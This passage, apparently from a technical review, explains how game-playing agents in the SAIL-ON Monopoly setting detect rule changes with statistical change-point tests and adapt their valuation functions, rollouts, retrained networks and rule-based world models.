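This removes the problem with short stretches, since the first roll of a new die leaves the odds at exactly 1. But not knowing the new odds weakens the evidence for a change. For the 60 rolls with 20 sixes, an agent that had suspected the right loaded die from the start would have odds of 139 to 1 in favour of it. An agent with ten imaginary rolls per face, which means expecting a modest bias, would have odds of only 2.7 to 1. With one imaginary roll per face, which treats every possible set of odds as equally likely, the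 evidence would favour a fair die by about five to one. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the imaginary rolls around the old odds when large changes are unlikely.

The test remains valid however often the agent checks. If the die is fair, the probability that the odds ever reach 1/u is at most u, even if the game goes on forever. If the die has been loaded from the start, the odds will eventually cross any threshold.

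### Tests built on e-values

If the die starts fair and changes later, thousands of fair rolls can outweigh the evidence from the loaded ones, because the test pools all the rolls since the beginning. The agent needs to restart the test, as CUSUM does, without knowing when the die changed.

Shin and colleagues provide a general way to do this. An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The gambler's money in the fair bet is an example. An *e-detector* combines many such bets, started at successive observations. In one version, the gambler adds a fresh $1 before each roll and stakes the whole pile. The rolls six, three, six produce:

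1. A six doubles the first $1 to $2.
2. The gambler adds $1, and the three reduces the $3 to $2.40.
3. The gambler adds another $1, and the six doubles the $3.40 to $6.80.

If the die is fair, the expected pile after t rolls is $t, the amount the gambler has put in. If the agent raises the alarm when the pile reaches $b, the mean time to a false alarm is at least b rolls.

An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an agent that doesn't know the new odds can average over several possibilities. It can run six versions, each betting that a different face's probability has risen to 1/3, and raise the alarm when their average reaches $1,000. This happens by the time the correct version reaches $6,000. The extra ln 6 of evidence takes about 22 more rolls, so not knowing which face is loaded increases the delay from roughly 84 rolls to 106. The false-alarm guarantee stays the same, unlike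 with the generalised likelihood ratio.

Shin and colleagues gave an example that needed no model of the odds. They tracked the points margin in every regular-season game the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team played from 2010–11 to 2017–18. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average from −1 or below to above +1. Their detector was guaranteed to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms. It signalled a change in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. A game-playing agent could monitor its income per round in the same way. This would detect a change that affected its results, but it would not identify the cause.

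Statisticians call the mean time to a false alarm the *average run length* (ARL). Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, warns that a good average can hide many early false alarms. For instance, a rule that raised a false alarm on the first roll in half of an agent's trials, and after 2,000 rolls in the rest, would have an average of about 1,000 rolls but ruin half the trials immediately.

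With an e-detector whose alarm threshold is b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t rolls is at most t/b, so with b = 1,000 it can't exceed 5% in the first 50 rolls. This is because the gambler has put in at most $t by roll t, so the pile can't be worth $b too often. Ramdas also proved a converse. Any alarm rule that meets a slightly stronger version of this bound, in which the monitoring period may depend on the data, is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

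The other paper, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026), considers an agent that has only a set of possible new distributions. One rule can detect all of them, with a delay that grows in proportion to ln γ and with control of early false alarms, if and only if there is a countable list of events such that every possible new distribution makes at least one event more likely than any old distribution could. Each event must concern a fixed number of observations. For dice, six events are enough, one for each face, because a loaded die has at least one face with a probability above 1/6.

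The theorem assumes that rolls are independent. If somebody replaced the dice with a program that ran through the six faces in a fixed order, each face would still come up a sixth of the time, and an agent that only counted faces would miss the change. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for observations that depend on earlier ones, which uses the probability of each result given all earlier results. An agent would need that version for a deck of cards dealt without replacement, where each draw changes the odds of the next.

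### Estimating the new odds

An alarm signals that the die has probably changed, but the agent also needs the new odds to work out where players are likely to land. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues estimate them with a *Dirichlet distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible set of odds. The agent updates the distribution after each roll and uses its peak, the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate, as the die's odds.

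In practice, this means adding imaginary rolls to the real ones. If the designer gives face i a prior weight of mᵢ imaginary rolls, and it comes up cᵢ times in n real ones, its estimated probability is

(mᵢ + cᵢ) / (M + n)

where M is the total prior weight. (In the usual notation, the Dirichlet parameter for each face is mᵢ + 1.) With a prior weight of 60, or ten imaginary rolls per face, the 20 sixes in 60 rolls give an estimate of (10 + 20) / (60 + 60) = 0.25. This is halfway between the fair value of 0.167 and the observed frequency of 0.333. The prior weight stops the agent from overreacting to a few lucky rolls, but it also slows down learning.

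Old rolls have the same effect as imaginary ones. Suppose the agent had already seen 6,000 fair rolls, including 1,000 sixes, and added the 60 new rolls, 20 of them sixes. Its estimate would be 1,020 / 6,060, or 0.168, barely above the 0.167 of a fair die. The agent would need about 6,000 rolls of the loaded die before its estimate reached 0.25. The formula for updating the odds is correct for a die that never changes, but it is badly misleading after a change.

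Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do not say how much prior weight their agent used, or whether it discarded old rolls after detecting a change. Their scores don't show either detail, because they combine dice changes with other novelties. An agent could report a loaded die correctly and still plan with nearly fair odds.

One remedy is to forget gradually. Xie and colleagues describe the *exponentially weighted moving average*, in which each new observation gets a fixed weight λ and the previous average gets the rest:

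new average = λ × new observation + (1 − λ) × old average

To estimate the probability of a six, the agent counts a six as 1 and anything else as 0. With λ = 1/60, its estimate would rise from 0.167 to about 0.27 on average within 60 rolls of the change, without an alarm. But the agent keeps discounting old rolls even when nothing has changed, so with a fair die the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.034 indefinitely, compared with 0.005 for an agent that used all 6,000 rolls.

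The alternative is to reset the counts when the alarm sounds. This keeps the estimate steady while the die stays the same, but a simple reset also throws away the rolls between the change and the alarm, which came from the new die. CUSUM's best estimate of when the die changed is the last time its score was zero, so the agent can keep the rolls since then and discard the rest.

Those rolls tend to exaggerate the bias because the agent picked them out for being unusual. If the alarm comes 40 rolls after the last zero, at least 18 of them must have been sixes, a frequency of at least 45% when the true probability is 33%. The agent therefore still benefits from giving its prior some weight after a reset.

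### Tracking the time since the last change

An agent can consider many possible reset points at once instead of choosing one. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) does this by tracking the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. (This differs from the average run length, which concerns false alarms.) The agent keeps a separate set of counts for each possible run length, along with the probability that the run length is correct.

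The method also needs a *hazard rate*, H, the probability that a change occurs at any given roll. In the simplest version this is constant, so H = 1/250 means that changes occur every 250 rolls on average. After each roll, the agent does the following:

1. For each possible run length r, it calculates how likely the roll was, using only the counts since that change and the prior weight. Call this πᵣ.
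2. It multiplies the old probability of r by πᵣ × (1 − H). This gives the case where the run continues and its length becomes r + 1.
3. It multiplies the old probability of each r by πᵣ × H and adds up the results. This gives the case where a change has just happened and the run length is zero.
4. It divides all these numbers by their total so that they add up to 1.
5. It adds the roll to the counts of every continuing run, and gives the new run only the prior weight.

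In symbols, before the division in step 4:

P(run grows to r + 1) = P(r) × πᵣ × (1 − H)

P(run length is 0) = Σ P(r) × πᵣ × H

The reset happens in step 5, so *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) classes the method as "runlength with prior reset". The agent predicts the next roll by averaging the predictions for all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so it never has to commit to a particular reset.

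For the agent that has seen 6,000 fair rolls followed by 60 with 20 sixes, the chance of another six is 0.168 if nothing has changed. If the die changed 60 rolls ago, and the prior weight is again ten imaginary rolls per face, the chance is 0.25. Another six would therefore multiply the odds of that change by about 1.5, and any other face would multiply them by about 0.9.

The 60 rolls favour a change at that exact moment by less than 3 to 1. With a hazard rate of 1/250, the prior odds against it were 249 to 1, so no change is still more than 90 times as likely. But changes at nearby moments would explain the rolls almost as well, and the agent adds up the probabilities of all of them.

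Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on measurements from drilling a well, daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero at points that matched visible jumps in the measurements. The researchers did not measure detection delays or false alarms. The computation per observation grows with the amount of data, but an agent can limit it by dropping very unlikely run lengths.

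An agent using the method in a SAIL-ON trial would also need a rule for sending its yes-or-no signal. The natural rule is to signal a change when the probability that one has occurred passes a threshold. Xie and colleagues report that a rule of this kind, devised by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm if the old odds, the new odds and the hazard rate are all known.

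The hazard rate is the hardest of these to justify in a game. Adams and MacKay used 1/250 for the well and stock-market data, where changes recur. At 200 rolls per game, a 100-game trial has 20,000 rolls, so the same rate would imply 80 changes when there is only one. A rate of 1/20,000 would be closer, but the odds against a change at any given roll would then start at about 20,000 to 1 instead of 249 to 1. With the loaded die from the CUSUM example, the agent would need about 53 more rolls to overcome that difference, even if it knew the die's new probabilities.

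## How does the agent revise its valuation of a position?

Detecting a loaded die or a higher fine helps an agent only if it changes the agent's moves. The agent chooses its moves using a *valuation function*, a formula or network that gives each position a number so that the agent can compare the positions its moves would lead to. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave their Monopoly agent a formula that takes rents, group sizes, dice odds and other facts about the game as separate inputs. When the agent detects a new value, it replaces the old one in the formula and keeps playing.

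### The four terms

The formula adds four amounts, all in dollars:

V(s) = assets + short-term rent balance + long-term rent balance + monopoly term

Here s is the position. The *assets* term is the total value of the agent's unmortgaged properties. It excludes cash, which affects the result only through the monopoly term.

The *short-term rent balance* is the rent the agent expects to collect over the next five turns, minus the rent it expects to pay. For each opponent g and each turn t from 1 to 5, the agent calculates

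Σ P(g, p, t) × r(p) − Σ P(agent, q, t) × r(q)

The first sum runs over the agent's own properties p, and the second over the opponent's properties q. P(g, p, t) is the probability that player g lands on property p on turn t, and r(p) is the rent there. The agent adds up the results for all opponents and all five turns. The landing probabilities depend on the dice and the current positions of the players' tokens. The agent assumes nobody will buy or build anything during those turns, which keeps the calculation manageable.

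The *long-term rent balance* is the same subtraction over five full circuits of the board. The players' present squares matter little over that distance, so the agent assumes that a player is equally likely to land on any property. This is only roughly true. The strategy guide *1000 Ways to Win Monopoly Games* gives computer-calculated chances per roll of 2.35% for Mediterranean Avenue and 3.49% for Illinois Avenue. The average over all 28 properties is about 2.9%, so a uniform figure overstates Mediterranean's traffic by 23% and understates Illinois's by 17%. But the guide's figures hold only for the standard board and two fair dice, so an agent that relied on them would have to recalculate them whenever a novelty moved the squares or changed the dice.

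The *monopoly term* estimates what the agent could earn by completing a colour group:

1. The agent estimates its funds after five circuits. It takes its cash, adds five payments for passing Go, and adds the long-term rent balance.
2. For each colour of which it owns at least one street, it imagines spending all those funds on the missing streets and then on as many buildings as it can afford.
3. It adds up the rents that the completed group would charge.
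4. It divides the total by 2 to the power of the number of streets still missing.
5. It keeps the highest result and ignores the other colours.

Suppose the agent owns St. James Place, one of the three orange streets. It has $500 in cash and a long-term rent balance of $100, so its estimated funds are 500 + (5 × 200) + 100 = $1,600. The other two orange streets cost $380. The remaining $1,220 pays for 12 houses at $100 each, four per street. The rents would then be $750, $750 and $800, for a total of $2,300. The agent is missing two streets, so it divides the total by 4 and gets $575.

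This term also discourages the agent from wasting money. Suppose it owns all three orange streets, with no houses on them, and has the same estimated funds of $1,600. It could afford three hotels, with rents totalling $2,900. If it first bought Atlantic Avenue for $260, it could afford only one hotel and eight houses, and the total rent would fall to $2,500. The purchase would add $260 to its assets and about $57 to the two rent balances but take $400 off the monopoly term, so the agent would decline.

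The formula is crude in other ways. Five turns of about seven squares each cover most of a circuit, so the two balances count much of the same rent. The agent also adds the monopoly term and the long-term balance with equal weight, although the first covers one visit to each street in a group and the second covers five circuits. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do not defend these weights, but they argue that the formula suits a changing game because it has few hand-tuned constants.

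### Why the agent looks only one move ahead

To choose a move, the agent simulates each option, applies the formula to the resulting position, and picks the one with the highest value. It does not consider what the other players might do next. Chess and Go programs search much further, often with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many continuations of the game and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far.

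Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give several reasons for not using deep search in Monopoly. A single roll, card or decision by an opponent can completely change the value of a position, so the search would have to cover a huge number of combinations. Players can also trade, build and mortgage during one another's turns. A good model of the opponents would narrow the search, but the agent had none, and the evaluators allowed only three hours per game.

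The problem is large because Monopoly allows so many possible trades. *Decision Making in Monopoly using a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues, 2021) lists 2,922 actions for a player in the four-player game, although the rules never allow all of them at once. Offers to swap one property for another account for 2,268 of these (3 opponents × 28 properties × 27 properties), even with the cash part of the offer left out. Offers to buy or sell for cash add 504 more, with only three possible prices.

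An earlier agent used Monte Carlo tree search, but its designer had to simplify the game by banning moves outside a player's own turn. According to Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, it also had access to a model of its opponent, and it won 63% of its games. The one-step agent won 76% before any novelty, without the simplified game or an opponent model, although the two agents did not face the same opponents.

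The other alternative was to train a large neural network to value positions, as AlphaGo's designers did. The researchers rejected this because they did not know which novelties to train for, and a trained network has no separate entry for a rent or a group size that the agent could replace.

Even this agent trades by fixed, hand-written rules rather than the formula, so a new value in the formula may not change how it trades.

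### Ruling out moves that risk bankruptcy

A move with a high expected value can still lose the game if one unlucky roll would bankrupt the agent. Before comparing values, the agent therefore discards every move that fails either of two conditions. The first is

cash + expected rent balance for the next round − cost of the move ≥ minimum reserve

The reserve is a fixed amount that covers bad luck with the Chance and Community Chest cards. The second condition protects against the worst rent the agent could face:

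cash + expected rent income + scaled mortgage value − cost of the move − worst possible rent > 0

The expected income and the worst rent are both for the next round. The scaled mortgage value is part of what the agent could raise by mortgaging its properties.

Suppose the agent has $700 and wants to spend $500 on houses. It expects to lose $20 in rent over the next round and keeps a reserve of $150. The first condition holds, because 700 − 20 − 500 = 180, which is above the reserve. But the rent on an opponent's hotel two squares ahead is $950. If the agent expects $30 in rent income and could raise $200 from mortgages, the second condition fails, because 700 + 30 + 200 − 500 − 950 = −520, so the agent doesn't build.

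The second condition depends only on whether the agent could reach the hotel, however unlikely that is. With two dice, the agent has a 1 in 36 chance of moving exactly two squares, which is enough to rule out the houses. With three dice, it must move at least three squares, so it can't land on the hotel. If the next-worst rent within reach is $50, the left-hand side becomes $380 and the agent can build.

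### Changing the dice

A change to the dice also affects the short-term rent balance. Suppose an opponent is on St. Charles Place, seven squares before the agent's hotel on Tennessee Avenue, where the rent is $950. Two dice total seven in 6 of their 36 combinations, so the expected rent from the next roll is 950 × 6/36, or about $158. With three dice, only 15 of 216 combinations total seven, and the expected rent falls to $66.

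The change raises the expected rent at other distances. The table gives the expected rent from one roll for a hotel with a rent of $950 at various distances from an opponent.

| Squares ahead of the opponent | Two dice | Three dice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $26 | $0 |
| 4 | $79 | $13 |
| 7 | $158 | $66 |
| 10 | $79 | $119 |
| 14 | $0 | $66 |

If the agent can afford only one such hotel and can put it seven or ten squares ahead of an opponent, it should choose seven when the game uses two dice and ten when it uses three. The order of the two options reverses when the agent recalculates the landing probabilities with the new dice, so it doesn't need a rule for this.

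Some changes to the dice barely affect the value of the current position. If one die shows a six a third of the time and the other is fair, the chance of rolling a total of seven is still exactly 1/6, because whatever the loaded die shows, one face of the fair die completes the seven. The chance of a twelve, however, doubles from 1/36 to 1/18. An agent that is slow to detect the loaded die still correctly values a hotel seven squares ahead of an opponent, but undervalues one twelve squares ahead by half.

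Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe the updated dice odds as an input to the short-term balance only, but the long-term balance also depends on them. With two dice, a player moves an average of seven squares at a time and stops about 5.7 times per circuit. With three dice, the average move is 10.5 squares and the player stops about 3.8 times. An agent that still assumed 5.7 stops would overestimate both its rent income and its rent payments over five circuits by 50%.

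### Changing the size of a colour group

Suppose a novelty changes New York Avenue, the third orange street, to another colour. The agent from the earlier example, which owns only St. James Place, then needs one more street to complete the orange group instead of two, so it divides the potential rent by 2 instead of 4.

The potential rent changes too, so the value of the orange group doesn't simply double. The agent now needs only Tennessee Avenue, which costs $180. That leaves $1,420 of its estimated funds, enough for a hotel on each street. The rent with hotels would be $950 per street, or $1,900 in all, and dividing by 2 gives $950. The monopoly term has risen from $575 to $950, so the agent will now pay more for Tennessee Avenue.

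The same calculation handles a much bigger change, the GNOME novelty that makes every street the same colour except for a small group. If that group is Boardwalk and Park Place, the large group has 20 streets. An agent that owns five of them is 15 short, so it divides their potential rent by 2¹⁵, or 32,768, leaving a negligible value. If the agent also owns Boardwalk, it divides the small group's potential rent by only 2. It will therefore concentrate on Park Place, which is one of the two sensible plans for that board.

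But the divisor doesn't depend on how hard the missing street is to get. Park Place counts as one missing street whether the bank still has it or an opponent owns it and refuses to sell. In the demonstration games where two players each held half of the small group and neither would trade, both would have kept valuing the group at half its potential rent, no matter how many offers had failed.

### Short rollouts in an updated simulator

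Several of the same researchers extended this design in the 2023 agent of Thai and colleagues. Instead of valuing the position immediately after a move, the new agent first plays on for a few steps in its own copy of the simulator. Such a simulated continuation is a *rollout*, and one that stops before the end of the game is a *truncated rollout*. The agent works as follows:

1. When it has characterised a novelty, it changes the relevant attributes in both the simulator and the valuation function.
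2. For each move available to it, it runs several rollouts under the updated rules. Each one stops after a fixed number of actions, or earlier if the game ends.
3. It values the position at the end of each rollout. Part of this value comes from another rollout in a simplified game, in which, for example, the agent can't buy or trade. The rest comes from the assets and monopoly terms.
4. It averages the results for each move and chooses the move with the highest average.

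The rollouts can account for rules that the 2021 formula leaves out, such as taxes. The formula counts rents but has no term for taxes. If a novelty stretches the $200 income tax square over five positions, a player with two dice will pay it about 0.7 times per circuit, or roughly $714 over five circuits. The 2021 agent would include $1,000 from Go in its estimated funds for those circuits, but not the tax. In the 2023 agent's rollouts, the simulated players pay the tax whenever they land on it, so the agent can account for at least the next few payments without a new term.

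Thai and colleagues compared this agent with a version that had no novelty handling. With novelty handling, the average win rate rose from 76% to 83% for action novelties, from 68% to 82% for relation novelties and from 73% to 90% for interaction novelties. The team ran these tests itself and switched detection, characterisation and adaptation on or off together, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the revised valuation.

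### Why a short rollout limits the damage from an error

Thai and colleagues kept the rollouts short mainly because each position has so many continuations. They add that short rollouts limit the effect of mistakes in characterising a novelty. If the agent has a rule wrong, each simulated action is another chance for the mistake to alter the game. Suppose the faulty rule affects 2% of actions. The chance that a rollout contains an error is then about 10% for five actions and 87% for 100.

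Errors can also compound, since each simulated position is the starting point for the next. If the simulator pays a player too much rent, that player may build a hotel it could not otherwise afford, which brings in more rent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that any agent planning with a faulty model tends to pick plans that look good only because of the model's errors, since it looks for the plan with the highest predicted value.

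An experiment in visual navigation fits this explanation. In *InJePA* (2026), an agent that planned four steps ahead reached its goal in 64% of attempts, while one that planned eight steps ahead did so in 58%. The model's prediction error was 19% higher at the eighth step than at the fourth. The researchers consider the growing error one possible cause of the lower success rate.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed the trade-off mathematically. They considered an agent that estimates its model from limited data and then plans with a *discount factor* γ, which reduces the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a planning horizon of about 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 steps, and 0.99 to about 100. If γ₀ is the discount factor for judging the agent's actual performance,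 then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent loses no more than

R(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2NΠ / δ) / 2n]

compared with the best possible policy. R is the largest reward available in one step, N is the number of combinations of state and action, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each combination. Π is the number of policies that could be best at the chosen γ.

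The first part is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which disappears when γ equals γ₀. The second is the loss from using an inaccurate model. Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies 1 / (1 − γ)² by 100, and Π grows as well, so a long horizon helps only if the agent has plenty of data. The pattern held in tests on 1,000 small random problems. An intermediate horizon tended to work best, and the best horizon became longer as the agent got more data.

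An agent in a SAIL-ON trial has very little data about the new rule, and having little data favours a short horizon. The agent also can't see all of its opponents' actions. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) derives a new bound on the same kind of loss and argues that short horizons can be especially useful when an agent sees only part of the state. However, both analyses deal with errors from limited data, and an agent that has attributed the change to the wrong rule may make the same mistake every time.

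Long rollouts can stay accurate. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) reports an experiment with a simulated pole-balancing task. The predictions drifted increasingly far from reality when the simulated agent followed a fixed list of actions, but they stayed close when it chose each action in response to the simulated state, even with a fairly inaccurate model. This result may not carry over to Monopoly, because an agent balancing a pole can correct a small error with its next push, while a player whom the simulator wrongly bankrupts is out of the game.

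Starting simulations from a real position also helps. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained agents partly on short simulated sequences that branched from states the agents had visited. This gave most of the benefit of a learned model without the usual problems of model error. The 2023 Monopoly agent similarly starts each rollout from the actual state of the game, so errors in one decision's rollouts don't carry over into the next.

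The protection is only partial, because the agent uses the same characterisation in the valuation function. Suppose it wrongly concludes that the orange hotel rents have doubled. A short rollout may never include a visit to an orange hotel, but the monopoly term in the final valuation will still use the doubled rents.

An agent can also play badly with a model that is nearly always right. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested a planning agent whose model of a small board game lacked one tiebreak rule. The model was correct for at least 98% of the positions the agent considered, but the agent scored only 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, whereas two agents with the full rules scored about 50% each. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent players. A short rollout from the middle of such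 a game would rarely reach the tiebreak, so the agent would have to allow for it in its valuation.

### Changes that the formula has no place for

The agent can adapt by replacing a number only if its formula already contains that number. As an example of a class novelty, Kejriwal and Thomas suggest a new kind of building besides houses and hotels. If the new building has a price and raises the rent, the agent could add it to the list of improvements in the monopoly term. If it exempts its owner from taxes instead, the 2021 formula has no term for that benefit. This may partly explain why that agent did badly on hard class novelties in the outside evaluation.

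A missing term can also make a bad move look good. Under the novelty that lets players borrow from one another, a loan of $300 would raise the 2021 agent's estimated funds by $300, enough for three more houses on the orange streets. The formula has no term for debt, so the agent would value the loan the same whether it had to repay $300 or $600. The 2023 agent would account for any repayment that fell within its rollouts, if it had added the loan rules to its simulator. It could still make the same mistake if the first repayment came after the rollouts ended.

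A subtler problem is that the hand-set constants don't change when the agent detects a novelty. These include the five turns and five circuits, the 2 in the divisor, the minimum cash reserve, and the equal weights of the four terms. For example, if a new card cost $500, a reserve that covers the standard cards would be too small, even if the agent knew exactly what the new card did.

Chess shows how far such constants can shift. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) trained AlphaZero on several variants of chess and estimated the value of each piece from 10,000 positions per variant. A queen was worth 9.5 pawns in ordinary chess and 9.49 when players could not castle. It was worth only 7.12 in a variant where pawns could advance two squares at any time, and 5.92 in a separate variant where they could step sideways. Neither pawn rule changes how a queen moves, but an agent that characterised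 either rule perfectly and kept the old piece values would make bad exchanges. The researchers got the new values from large numbers of practice games under the new rules, which the SAIL-ON agents were not allowed to play.

One possible solution is to write a new valuation formula for the changed game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives a game's rules and records of some randomly played games, then writes a simulator in Python and several candidate valuation functions. The researchers can check the simulator against the recorded games, but they have no correct values for checking the valuation functions, so they run a tournament between the candidates and keep the winner. A new formula could include a term for debt or tax exemptions.

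Their system had the rules in writing and built its simulator before it started playing. A Monopoly agent facing a hidden novelty would first have to work out the new rule. If it got the rule wrong and held the tournament in its own simulator, it would pick the formula that performed best under the mistaken rule.

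## How do agents that learned the game by practice cope?

An agent that learns Monopoly by *reinforcement learning* plays a very large number of games and, after each batch, adjusts a neural network so that moves that led to rewards become more likely. The network may be a *policy network*, which turns a position into a probability for each move, or a *value network*, which estimates how well the game will go from that position. Many agents have both. What the agent has learned about rents is stored in thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which also determine when it mortgages and what it offers for a railroad. If the rent on Illinois Avenue changes, nobody can simply replace the old rent with the new one, because the agent has no formula that contains it and no single weight that stores it.

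Giving the network the current rent as an input doesn't solve the problem. If the rent was $20 in every practice game, the agent never had to learn how its play should differ at $100. The network will still produce an output for $100, but no practice game has tested whether that output makes sense.

### Skills that depend on the old game

A trained agent can fail even when a change makes the game easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on altered Atari video games without letting them practise the new versions. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in the altered version the cars stand still. The researchers also tested people, who each had 10 to 15 minutes of practice on one of 15 games. People scored higher on the altered version than on the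 original in 13 games and lower in two. The most robust of the standard agents, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, although its average across a wider set of altered games stayed above the level of expert humans.

The researchers blame shortcuts. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by tracking the paddle instead of the ball. It then plays badly if the opponent stops moving. A Monopoly agent could learn that orange streets are good to own without learning that their rents are the reason, and keep buying them after the rents fall to zero.

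### Retraining and forgetting

An agent can adapt to changed rules by practising the new game, but Balloch (2024) points out in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* that an agent in use can't always go offline to do this. Somebody also has to collect data from the new game first, while the agent is still playing it badly. Training on new data alone can also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the network loses old skills as its weights change to fit the new task.

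Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with a simulated car that had to learn four kinds of parking, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. The tasks differed only in the angle of the parking spaces. They compared three agents:

- PPO, a standard method that learns a policy directly and discards its data after each update, lost most of its skill at the first task soon after the second began.
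- Drama, which trains its policy inside a learned world model, did the same.
- SAC, which keeps its last million steps in a *replay buffer* and continues to train on them, held on to the first task until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data had replaced much of the old.

The networks were large enough for all four tasks. When the researchers mixed the tasks at random, each agent learned them about as well as it had learned each one alone. The researchers also tried *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but PPO's average change in performance on those tasks improved only from −0.904 to −0.764.

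An agent that retrains after a rule change still needs much of what it learned before, because most of the old game carries over into the new one. If the jail fine goes up, for example, the agent still needs what it knew about trading and building. Forgetting the parts that don't carry over would do no harm in a SAIL-ON trial, because the old game never returns.

### A graph of the game and its rules

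In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) gave a Monopoly agent a written record of the game alongside its network. The record is a *knowledge graph*, a set of links that each relate two things, such as "Boardwalk – colour – blue". Some links, such as who owns a street, change during ordinary play, while others, such as colours and prices, should stay fixed. A second graph holds the rules, each with preconditions, an action and a resulting change. For example, a player on Baltic Avenue who rolls a five moves to Vermont Avenue.

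The agent first plays enough games to record the fixed links and the rules, then treats any change to them as a novelty. If Boardwalk turns lime green, for instance, a link to lime green replaces its link to blue. To detect a change in the dice, the agent has to watch the rolls until it is confident that the odds have shifted.

When the rule graph predicts a move's outcome badly, the agent searches for a better graph:

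1. It generates *neighbouring* graphs, each of which differs from the current one by a small change. It can add a newly seen fact to a rule's preconditions, drop preconditions that the current state doesn't meet, or add a new rule.
2. It puts these in a queue, with the neighbours of the most accurate graphs first.
3. It uses each graph in turn to predict the same move. If one comes closer to the real outcome than the best so far, the agent continues from there.
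4. It stops when the error falls below a threshold or no candidates remain.

This search can change a rule's preconditions, which HYDRA's numerical repairs could not. But its measure of error is coarse. Most one-unit mistakes, such as a wrong owner or a missing house, count as 1, and the total error is the square root of the sum of the squares. The researchers set the threshold at 4, which allows 15 such mistakes at once. They measured errors in unbounded quantities as a proportion. If that includes cash, a player with $1,500 who pays a fine of $200 instead of $50 adds only about 0.1 to the error, so the search would miss a change that an exact comparison would detect immediately.

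Researchers at the institute that built GNOME wrote the novelties for the detection test and kept them secret. The agent detected 73.8% of them, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms. The paper's average detection time of 5.86 steps also counts games in which the agent missed the novelty. Its win rate did not always drop in those games, so some of the missed novelties may have needed no response. The paper gives the number of novelties only as "n", so it is hard to judge how much the absence of false alarms proves.

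In a separate experiment on recovery, Peng and colleagues trained two agents against a hand-written opponent. One had an ordinary network, while the other also received the part of the state graph close to the current position. The researchers then raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut their rent to $0. Players start with $1,500, so buying one property at the new price would use up almost all of an agent's starting money. Both agents' win rates fell from about 48% to about 25%, then returned to about 50% with retraining. The agent with the graph recovered significantly sooner.

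However, this retraining took place offline, which the SAIL-ON rules did not allow. The researchers expected similar results from an agent that trained while playing, but did not test this. They also proposed that the agent practise the changed game between real moves, using its rule graph as a simulator, but the recovery experiment left the graph out. They tested the graph only on predicting the next state. After training on up to 200 turns from one game, it did much better than random guessing, but its error never reached zero.

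### WorldCloner

Several of the same researchers later tested the whole sequence, from detection to simulated practice, in a simpler game. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) built WorldCloner, an agent for small grids with keys, doors and lava. It has a policy network trained with PPO and a world model made of rules.

Each rule consists of a range of states, an action and an effect. A rule might state that "forward" moves the agent one square east if it is facing east and its column is between 1 and 5. For a feature without an order, such as the colour of a key, the rule lists the allowed values. After each action, the agent compares the result with its rules and does one of four things:

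1. *No change.* A rule covers the state and predicts the right effect, so the agent leaves it alone.
2. *Rule creation.* No rule fits, so the agent writes a new one that covers only this exact state.
3. *Rule relaxation.* A rule predicts the right effect but its range excludes this state, so the agent widens the range.
4. *Collision resolution.* A rule covers the state but predicts the wrong effect. The agent splits the rule's range and then creates or widens another rule to cover the state.

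The agent can therefore correct a prediction after one observation, but the correction may be very narrow. Suppose WorldCloner played Monopoly and had a rule that the jail fine is $50 for any player with $50 to $1,500. If a player with $600 is fined $200, the agent splits the old range at $600 and writes a new rule for that amount alone. It would still predict a $50 fine for a player with $700. Thai and colleagues' agent would correctly predict $200, because its designers wrote the fine as one variable that applies to every player.

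WorldCloner stops learning once it plays well, and starts again when it detects a novelty. It raises an alarm if the same rule fails n times in a row, or if its predictions from the same state fail on more than n visits in a row. The researchers used n = 2, which Balloch describes as a compromise between false alarms and missed novelties. Two failures are strong evidence of a novelty in these grids, where an action in a given state always has the same result. They might be weak evidence in a dice game, where a rule whose prediction failed by chance one time in ten would fail twice in a row about once every 110 uses. The rules can store several possible effects with their probabilities, but the experiments did not test this.

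After an alarm, the agent updates its rules and trains the policy network on 60% real and 40% simulated play. With more simulated play, it did not fully recover its performance.

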